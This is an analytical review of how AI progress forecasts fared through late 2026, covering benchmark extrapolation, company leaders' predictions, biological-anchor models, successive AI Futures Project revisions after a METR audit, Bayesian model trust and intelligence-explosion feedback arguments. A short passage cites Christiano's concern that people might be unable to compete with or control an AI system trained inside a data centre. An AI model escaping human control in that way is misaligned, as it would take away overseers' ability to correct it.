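| Trend | Doublings in 22 months | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
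|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 3.1 | 2.2 hours |
| Halfway between | 4.7 | 6.6 hours |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 6.3 | 19.5 hours |

The middle forecast is wrong by a factor of three whichever trend holds. This can be sensible for someone who must give a single number, since picking the wrong trend means an error of nearly ninefold. But if the faster trend continues, everyone who hedged this way will be too low on every question that depends on it. Averaging hundreds of forecasts can't remove an error they all share. A forecast with two peaks, one for each trend, would have been more informative than any single median.

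Todd also wrongly assumed that benchmark scores rise in a straight line. When a score is low, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, because both roughly double the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. On FrontierMath, that ratio rose 33-fold during 2025, from 1:49 to about 2:3. Nine more months at the same pace would have given a score of 90% in September 2026, close to the actual 94%.

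This calculation makes the method look better than it is, because it treats o3's sudden jump as part of a steady trend. Starting from o3's 24% instead gives only 54% for September 2026. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved.

### Amodei's 90% and other predictions by company leaders

Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that whatever they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

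The best-known case is Dario Amodei's March 2025 statement that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts it as a miss. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, 18 months after Amodei spoke. That is the upper limit of Todd's rule, although Anthropic may have passed 90% earlier.

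Anthropic is also an unusually favourable place to test Amodei's prediction, because its programmers get its newest models first and many of them work on improving those models. Amodei had not limited the prediction to his own company, and Anthropic's figure doesn't show what share of the code at banks, hospitals or car makers comes from AI. The prediction had not come true for code in general by its original date, and there is no comparable count to show how late it is.

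Other predictions in the ledger did no better. Of the five settled by September 2026, only one was marked correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year. Counting Altman's as a miss is debatable, because companies were already paying for coding agents by then.

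### Whether nearly everyone was too slow

The ledger and Todd's review give opposite impressions partly because they cover different predictions. The ledger records the most prominent public claims, and predictions that AI will improve at the usual rate rarely become prominent. Todd mostly reviews median forecasts of benchmark scores, which AI companies work hard to raise. He credits Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, with foreseeing the progress in mathematics in July 2025, but when enough people make predictions, someone will usually be right.

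Checking forecasts before their target date also favours Todd's conclusion. AI can pass a forecast for 2030 in 2026 if the forecast was too slow, but one that was too fast can't be proved wrong until 2030. Even if half of a panel's forecasts for 2030 were too slow and half too fast, the only errors that could be identified in 2026 would be forecasts that were too slow. LEAP's misses are too large to dismiss for this reason, since AI passed some of the forecasts four years early. But they don't show what share of the panel's forecasts will turn out too slow.

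The AI 2025 survey doesn't have this problem because all its deadlines have passed. Of its five benchmark forecasts, two were about right, two were too low and one was too high. Respondents also forecast far too little revenue and too much public concern. These results support a milder version of Todd's claim.

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) describes a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved questions that found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster AI progress than occurred, the opposite of the errors in 2025 and 2026. Older records don't show a permanent bias, so anyone who responds to the recent errors by speeding up every forecast is assuming that AI will keep progressing faster than expected over the next few years.

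Todd and most other forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and he judges they were right. In the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one superforecaster compares AI's capabilities to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, because companies must deal with one city's regulations after another.

Even so, forecasters underestimated how much people would use and pay for AI. Most LEAP forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%. The errors in revenue forecasts were larger. These results are compatible with little change in GDP, because $100 billion in AI revenue is about 0.3% of the roughly $30 trillion US economy. AI revenue could double again and barely change GDP, so an accurate forecast of GDP in 2026 is weak evidence that the forecaster understood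 how fast AI was improving.

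## How forecasts of AGI dates have changed

Researchers could score the panels' forecasts because the deadlines had passed or AI had overtaken the predictions, but neither is true of AGI forecasts. However, forecasters have repeatedly revised their AGI dates, usually with reasons, and these revisions are evidence of how well their methods work.

### Forecasts based on the brain

The oldest numerical method compares computers with the human brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations per second the brain performs and when computers would match it. In 1988 he predicted AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same method around 2000 and predicted the late 2020s, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*.

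Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much compute it would take to train a system comparable to the brain. It then used trends in spending, computing prices and algorithmic efficiency to forecast when a developer could afford that much effective compute. Her median forecast was 2050, and in 2022 she brought it forward to about 2040.

Cotra's forecasts of spending and prices were close to what happened, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* Her forecast of algorithmic efficiency was far too low: she expected it to improve by about 30% a year, and it improved by about 200%. She had warned in her report that she had done very little research into that trend.

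An error like this compounds each year. Suppose AGI needed ten orders of magnitude more effective compute than the largest model of 2020, and training compute grew 3.6-fold a year. Reaching that level would take 15 years if algorithms improved by 30% a year, just under ten if they improved threefold a year, and seven and a half at the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues later estimated.

Davidson built a similar model that also allowed for AI speeding up research. It originally predicted AGI in 2040, but with newer data on compute and algorithms it gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. By December 2025, a combined forecast from Metaculus and Manifold, a prediction market site, put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50%, twenty years earlier than Cotra's original median.

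### Medians from April 2025 to November 2026

The AI Futures Project has changed the milestones it forecasts as well as the dates, so the table gives the milestone beside each median. The Automated Coder (AC) is slightly easier to reach than the Superhuman Coder (SC), and the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is harder than either.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
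| April 2025 | 2028 (intelligence explosion) | 2030 (SC) | November 2033 (SC) |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Late 2029 (AC) | Early 2032 (AC) | — |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 (AC) | Mid-2030 (AC) | 2031 (SC) |
| August 2026 | About the end of 2028 (SAR) | Slightly earlier than in April (AC) | — |
| November 2026 | 2027 (SAR) | 2027 (SAR) | — |

Kokotajlo's first entry uses Alexander's term for the period when AI rapidly improves itself. FutureSearch says its forecast moved from 2032 to 2031, but 2032 was the date it calculated before adjusting for other factors. Its adjusted forecast was November 2033, so the change may have been closer to two or three years.

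FutureSearch also published a chart of each forecaster's predictions for the superhuman coder. Its later figures for Kokotajlo and Lifland are their medians for the automated coder (AC), an easier milestone. The chart therefore understates how much later their forecasts moved during 2025.

Kokotajlo attributed that delay to better forecasting models and slightly slower progress than he had expected. Jurkovic's median also slipped, from three years away to four. Greenblatt lengthened his forecast in August 2025, because neither the expansion of reinforcement learning nor several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's had produced the large jump he had thought plausible. Without such a jump, he thought, AIs were unlikely to manage month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, and most of the remaining ways to automate AI research by then required a breakthrough that pushed progress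 above the trend.

He also considered the counterargument that steady progress in 2025 made the time-horizon trend more trustworthy, which could raise the chance of automated research by 2033 while lowering the chance by 2028. He didn't think this outweighed the disappointment.

In April 2026, AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier mainly because time horizons were growing faster. It also gave some weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting that research would soon be automated. If nobody at those companies expected an automated coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that one would arrive by then, so the fact that some people there do expect one must count slightly in favour.

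FutureSearch's reasons in April had less to do with coding. It was struck by how closely events matched the scenario, including the Pentagon's dealings with AI companies and the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview. These matches are good reasons to take the scenario more seriously, but they are weak evidence of how soon a company could do without its programmers.

### The argument over whether 2027 had been abandoned

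Newspapers had compared the old mode, the scenario's 2027, with new medians. For Lifland, that comparison gives a shift of about five years, to early 2032, but his own median had moved by only about two years, from 2030.

Lifland's later forecast still gave the critics some support. In December 2025 he gave a 10% chance of an automated coder (AC) by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. The AI Futures Project later described the median as early 2032. In April 2025, 2027 had been among the most likely years for the superhuman coder, a stricter milestone. By December he considered arrival that early possible but unlikely.

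Kokotajlo's intuition was that an AC couldn't be more than five years away, given how much AI had improved in the previous five. He settled on a later date partly because he decided this intuition was probably wrong. He mostly followed the AI Futures Model, while giving some weight to his own view. Eleven months later, progress on the measure that mattered most to him had been faster than the model predicted.

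### The November 2026 update

On 10 November, five days after METR's audit of Anthropic, the new update's six forecasters all predicted that an SAR would probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) arriving before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. All the forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given an SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

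METR's report was the biggest influence, but Lifland and colleagues also extended several trends:

| Method | Date for an SAR | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Extend AIs' research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | Progress stays at its recent pace |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 | Growth is exponential and staff judge it well |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that is automated | Late 2027 | Past automation is a guide to the remaining tasks |
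| Extend the research uplift from each ECI point | July or December 2027 | The effect of each point keeps growing |
| Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 | AI can sustain a software-only take-off |

The research-taste calculation is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. It leaves out any further speedup from automation, so its early date comes from the recent pace of progress alone. Whether the forecasters use fixed inputs or allow for uncertainty in them changes the date by only two months, between July and September.

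Uplift gives the latest date. The forecasters think assuming exponential growth may make this date too late, because automation should make uplift rise faster near the end. But people may also exaggerate how much AI helps them, which would make the date too early.

The automation method is easier to check by hand. Anthropic estimates, based on ratings by its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. If the share keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it reaches 100% in February 2028. If the share instead follows an S-shaped curve, with its odds multiplying by the same factor every six months, it reaches 99% around June 2027. The forecasters' estimate of late 2027 falls between these dates. Leading a task under human supervision is not the same as replacing the supervisor, so neither calculation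 gives an exact arrival date for an SAR.

The ECI method estimates how much faster research becomes each time the best model gains a point on the index. The forecasters infer that this speed-up per point has been growing, and they extend the growth in a straight line. This gives a date of December 2027 if staff accurately reported how much AI helped them, and July 2027 if AI had hardly helped a year earlier and the speed-up all came afterwards. The second date is earlier because the speed-up would have had to grow more steeply.

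Unlike the other forecasts, Davidson's model assumes that AI can keep accelerating its own development without more chips. Under that assumption, it predicts superintelligence in about a year, which requires an SAR before then. The model gives no date without that assumption.

### Filtering the old model

The forecasters also took the AI Futures Model's simulations and discarded every one that didn't match the 1.7-fold speed-up they had inferred from METR's report. The remaining simulations had a median SAR date of February 2027, several months earlier than the date from the research-taste extrapolation. In the typical remaining simulation, AIs already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026, and automation then sped up progress further.

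Filtering is a reasonable way to learn from new evidence if the model's structure is correct and only its inputs were wrong. But with Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 4% of simulations had reached that speed-up by November, so filtering 10,000 simulations would leave fewer than 400, and those would have the most unusual inputs. If the model was wrong for some other reason, the remaining simulations could match November's figure and still be badly wrong about December.

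A second filter suggests that this concern is justified. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later, because most of the surviving simulations had been accelerating even more steeply. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is already fast, since the gain above 1 grows from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling about every 3.3 months.

Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the model's failure in its inputs and equations but reached no strong conclusion. They published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and said the modelling might contain errors, but probably none that would change the main result.

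### How much a surprise should reduce trust

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how far to lower one's trust in a model after a surprise. If *E* is the surprising result, then

P(model is sound given E) = P(sound) × P(E if sound) / [P(sound) × P(E if sound) + P(unsound) × P(E if unsound)].

The August model gave the November speed-up a 4% chance. Suppose, for illustration, that someone was 70% confident in the model and thought the speed-up had a 30% chance if the model was unsound. After the speed-up, Bayes' rule would lower their confidence in the model to 0.7 × 0.04 / (0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.3), or about 24%.

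That treats the speed-up as a known fact, when it is an estimate based partly on METR's judgement. Suppose METR's method would point to at least 1.7 in 60% of cases where the truth is that high, but also in 15% of cases where it is lower. The result is then much less surprising even if the model is sound, because the estimate might simply be too high:

| Chance of such a speed-up if the model is unsound | Remaining trust if the speed-up is certain | Remaining trust if the estimate may be wrong |
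|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 67% |
| 30% | 24% | 58% |
| 60% | 13% | 48% |

The last column is closer to the real situation, because METR wouldn't have been surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3, and Tadepalli disputes how much of it came from AI. There is reason to trust the August model less than before, but not enough to treat it as refuted.

A model that makes many predictions will get some unlikely results by chance. If it makes 20 independent predictions, there is a 56% chance that at least one outcome will fall in a range to which the model gave a 4% probability. This is only a small defence of the model, because the rest of it depends on the speed-up from AI. The developers had also changed the model in August in a way that slowed its predicted take-off, just before evidence arrived that the prediction was already too slow.

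### Other revisions in November

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his forecast by more than most. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. By 13 November he expected AIs as good as the best human researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and AIs at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's progress in subjects where answers can be checked, such as mathematics, had persuaded him that AI could make similar progress in AI research, and he cited METR's audit as evidence that it was already doing so.

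Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board, was more alarmed about the next year. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he estimated about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. He said his thinking had shifted from a hypothetical risk at some point in the future to a severe one within six to twelve months.

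Other forecasters changed their dates less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) gave an SAR in 2027 a somewhat less than 50% chance. He said he would be surprised, but not shocked, if there was still nothing close to an SAR at the end of 2028 even though nobody had slowed down. He worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, debated Kokotajlo later that month. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. They agreed that the gap between their probabilities was not huge, although their median dates are more than a decade apart. A modest difference in the chance of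 a very fast outcome can separate the medians this much, because whatever doesn't happen quickly may take a long time.

### From automated research to general ability

The strongest case against AGI in 2027 accepts that AI research is speeding up. Tadepalli argues that METR measured progress in automating AI research, not progress towards an AI that matches experts at everything. People with long timelines often expected research to become automated but doubted that an automated researcher would quickly become good at other work. Nothing in METR's report should change their minds about that.

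AI research is unusually convenient for an AI to learn because much of it happens on computers, many results have a score, and the company training the AI owns the data. To train an AI to do a doctor's or negotiator's work, developers may have to collect data outside the company, and outcomes may take months or years to become clear. An SAR could design a better training method in a day and still have to wait for the data. Tadepalli finds this kind of bottleneck plausible for tasks without clear answers, but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a firm position.

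Reed (2026) makes a related objection in *The Goodhart Singularity*. The AI industry set out to build general intelligence but has increasingly concentrated on coding and AI research. The companies assume that general superintelligence will follow soon after they automate research. Reed calls this a natural inference but disputes it. If companies choose their training to improve one kind of work, success at that work is weaker evidence of general ability.

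The AI Futures Model can't settle this because it mainly tracks how fast AI software improves. Its TED-AI dates depend on a guess about how far that improvement carries over to other fields, and its developers said in December 2025 that this translation from research ability to general ability was "very rough".

The guess has a large effect on the forecast. Suppose an SAR has a 70% chance of arriving in 2027 and TED-AI can't come before it. A 50% chance of TED-AI by the end of the year then requires a 71% chance that the SAR, if it arrives, leads to TED-AI within the few months left. If that chance is only 20%, the forecast for TED-AI falls to 14%, while the SAR forecast stays at 70%. In December 2025 Lifland had given only a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow an AC within a year, though an AC is easier to reach than an SAR, and superintelligence is harder to reach than TED-AI.

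Christiano replies that people might still be unable to compete with or control a system trained entirely inside a data centre. He may be right, but a system wouldn't need to match top experts at virtually every task to be that dangerous. It could be far better than people at research and hacking but worse at jobs that depend on local experience. If so, the danger he describes could come before TED-AI.

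In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel also takes current models' weaknesses seriously. He says he has argued for a year and a half that their limited ability to learn makes them less productive, and he rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work. He expects automated researchers to overcome these weaknesses by fitting many years of progress into one. That assumes more research is what is needed, which Tadepalli doubts.

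### Whether the feedback loop can sustain itself

An intelligence explosion also requires each improvement in AI to lead to a large enough further improvement. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times as strong as it is now just to sustain itself.

Suppose an initial gain of one unit helps researchers produce a further gain of *g* units, which produces *g*² more, and so on. If *g* is less than 1, the gains shrink and their total is 1/(1 − *g*). If *g* is 1, each gain is as large as the last, and if *g* is above 1, each is larger. A *g* of 0.1 or 0.2 is a tenth or a fifth of the level at which the gains stop shrinking, and the feedback then adds only 11% or 25% to the original gain.

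Naam expects a weak loop, arguing that real research is harder than benchmarks, that returns to impressive AI results diminish sharply, and that companies need exponentially more resources to maintain the same pace. They may even need better AI just to avoid slowing down. In that case, AI could do a growing share of the research without making overall progress any faster.

He also argued that progress wasn't showing signs of a runaway acceleration. Six weeks later, METR's audit found that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace, which weakened this argument. But a doubling doesn't prove there is a self-sustaining feedback loop. If AI gives a company a one-time boost and further ideas then get harder to find, the company's pace can rise and then level off or fall back.

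Naam acknowledged that forecasters had often underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same, and he called for better data. Even if he is right, AI could reach the later milestones without an explosion, because companies keep adding chips. The feedback loop mostly determines whether reaching them takes months or many years.

### Leading indicators

Forecasters can test some of this before the end of 2027. The filtered simulations give even odds that an SAR arrives by February 2027, so by that summer it should be clear whether most of the simulations were too fast. They also imply that AIs matched the median researcher's taste in September 2026, which researchers could check by having people and AIs choose experiments and then running those experiments.

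The evidence on research taste conflicts. In August, Lifland and colleagues cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on tasks with checkable answers. In November, METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations AIs had designed for them were useful. AIs may have good taste only when they have a score to aim for, which would support Tadepalli's view of the later step.

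An indicator is useful only if the two sides expect different results. Erdil predicts that by next year AIs will beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. He also has a median of 2040 for full automation, so success at these tasks wouldn't show that he was wrong about the date. A better test would track AI progress on work that companies don't specifically train for and can't score automatically. If AIs improved at that work as quickly as at research, the case for a short step from SAR to TED-AI would be much stronger.

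### Whether the revisions are predictable

Another test is whether forecasters' revisions predictably go in one direction. They shouldn't, because a forecaster who expects to raise a probability next month should raise it now.

This applies to the probability of AGI by a fixed date, not to the median arrival date. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the median is always about six and a half years away. Each year without AGI therefore moves the median a year later, even though the forecaster has made no mistake.

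The rule also limits how often large revisions should happen. Lifland published a 10% chance of an AC by the middle of 2027, so his estimate for the end of that year was perhaps about 15%. If so, he should have seen at most a 30% chance of that estimate later reaching 50%, because otherwise the average of his later estimates would be more than 15%. By November he expected the harder SAR in 2027. One such jump is unusual, but it isn't evidence of a mistake in how he revises his views.

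In 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its dates later, and in April, August and November 2026 it moved them earlier. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time, so the 2026 revisions are far too little evidence to establish a bias. Moravec's revision from 2010 to 2040 shows that forecasts can also start out much too early.

Mowshowitz makes a better argument that November's revisions were predictable, because Anthropic and OpenAI had described their faster internal progress for months before METR confirmed it. Tadepalli, by contrast, suspects that people reacted strongly to METR's report but not to evidence for slower progress, such as OpenAI's survey and Google's return to the frontier.

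In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) offers a social explanation for such swings. He thinks the competitive AI community in San Francisco amplifies any concern about AI, and recalls that the main risks people feared in 2023 and 2024 didn't arrive on the predicted dates. But the same community lengthened its forecasts in 2025 when progress disappointed some members, so fear can't explain every revision.

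### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project clarified that its forecast dates assume AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. Before then, some of its forecasters had assumed this and others had not, even though their supporting material implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns. Some of the earlier medians may therefore not be comparable with the later ones.

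If companies or governments slow development substantially, the forecast for 2027 will never resolve. This would also distort the forecasters' record, because people are more likely to slow development when AI is advancing quickly. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and that people slow development in 60% of the fast cases but only 10% of the slow ones. Only 31% of the cases without a slowdown would then have fast progress, so a forecaster who correctly gave fast progress a 50% chance would look too aggressive.

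A short pause creates a smaller version of the problem, because it is unclear whether an SAR in February 2028 after a two-month pause counts as a success. Forecasters could settle this now by stating how long a pause must last to void the forecast and whether shorter pauses extend the deadline. They could also publish a second probability that includes the chance of a slowdown, which anyone could score at the end of 2027 regardless of what companies and governments did.
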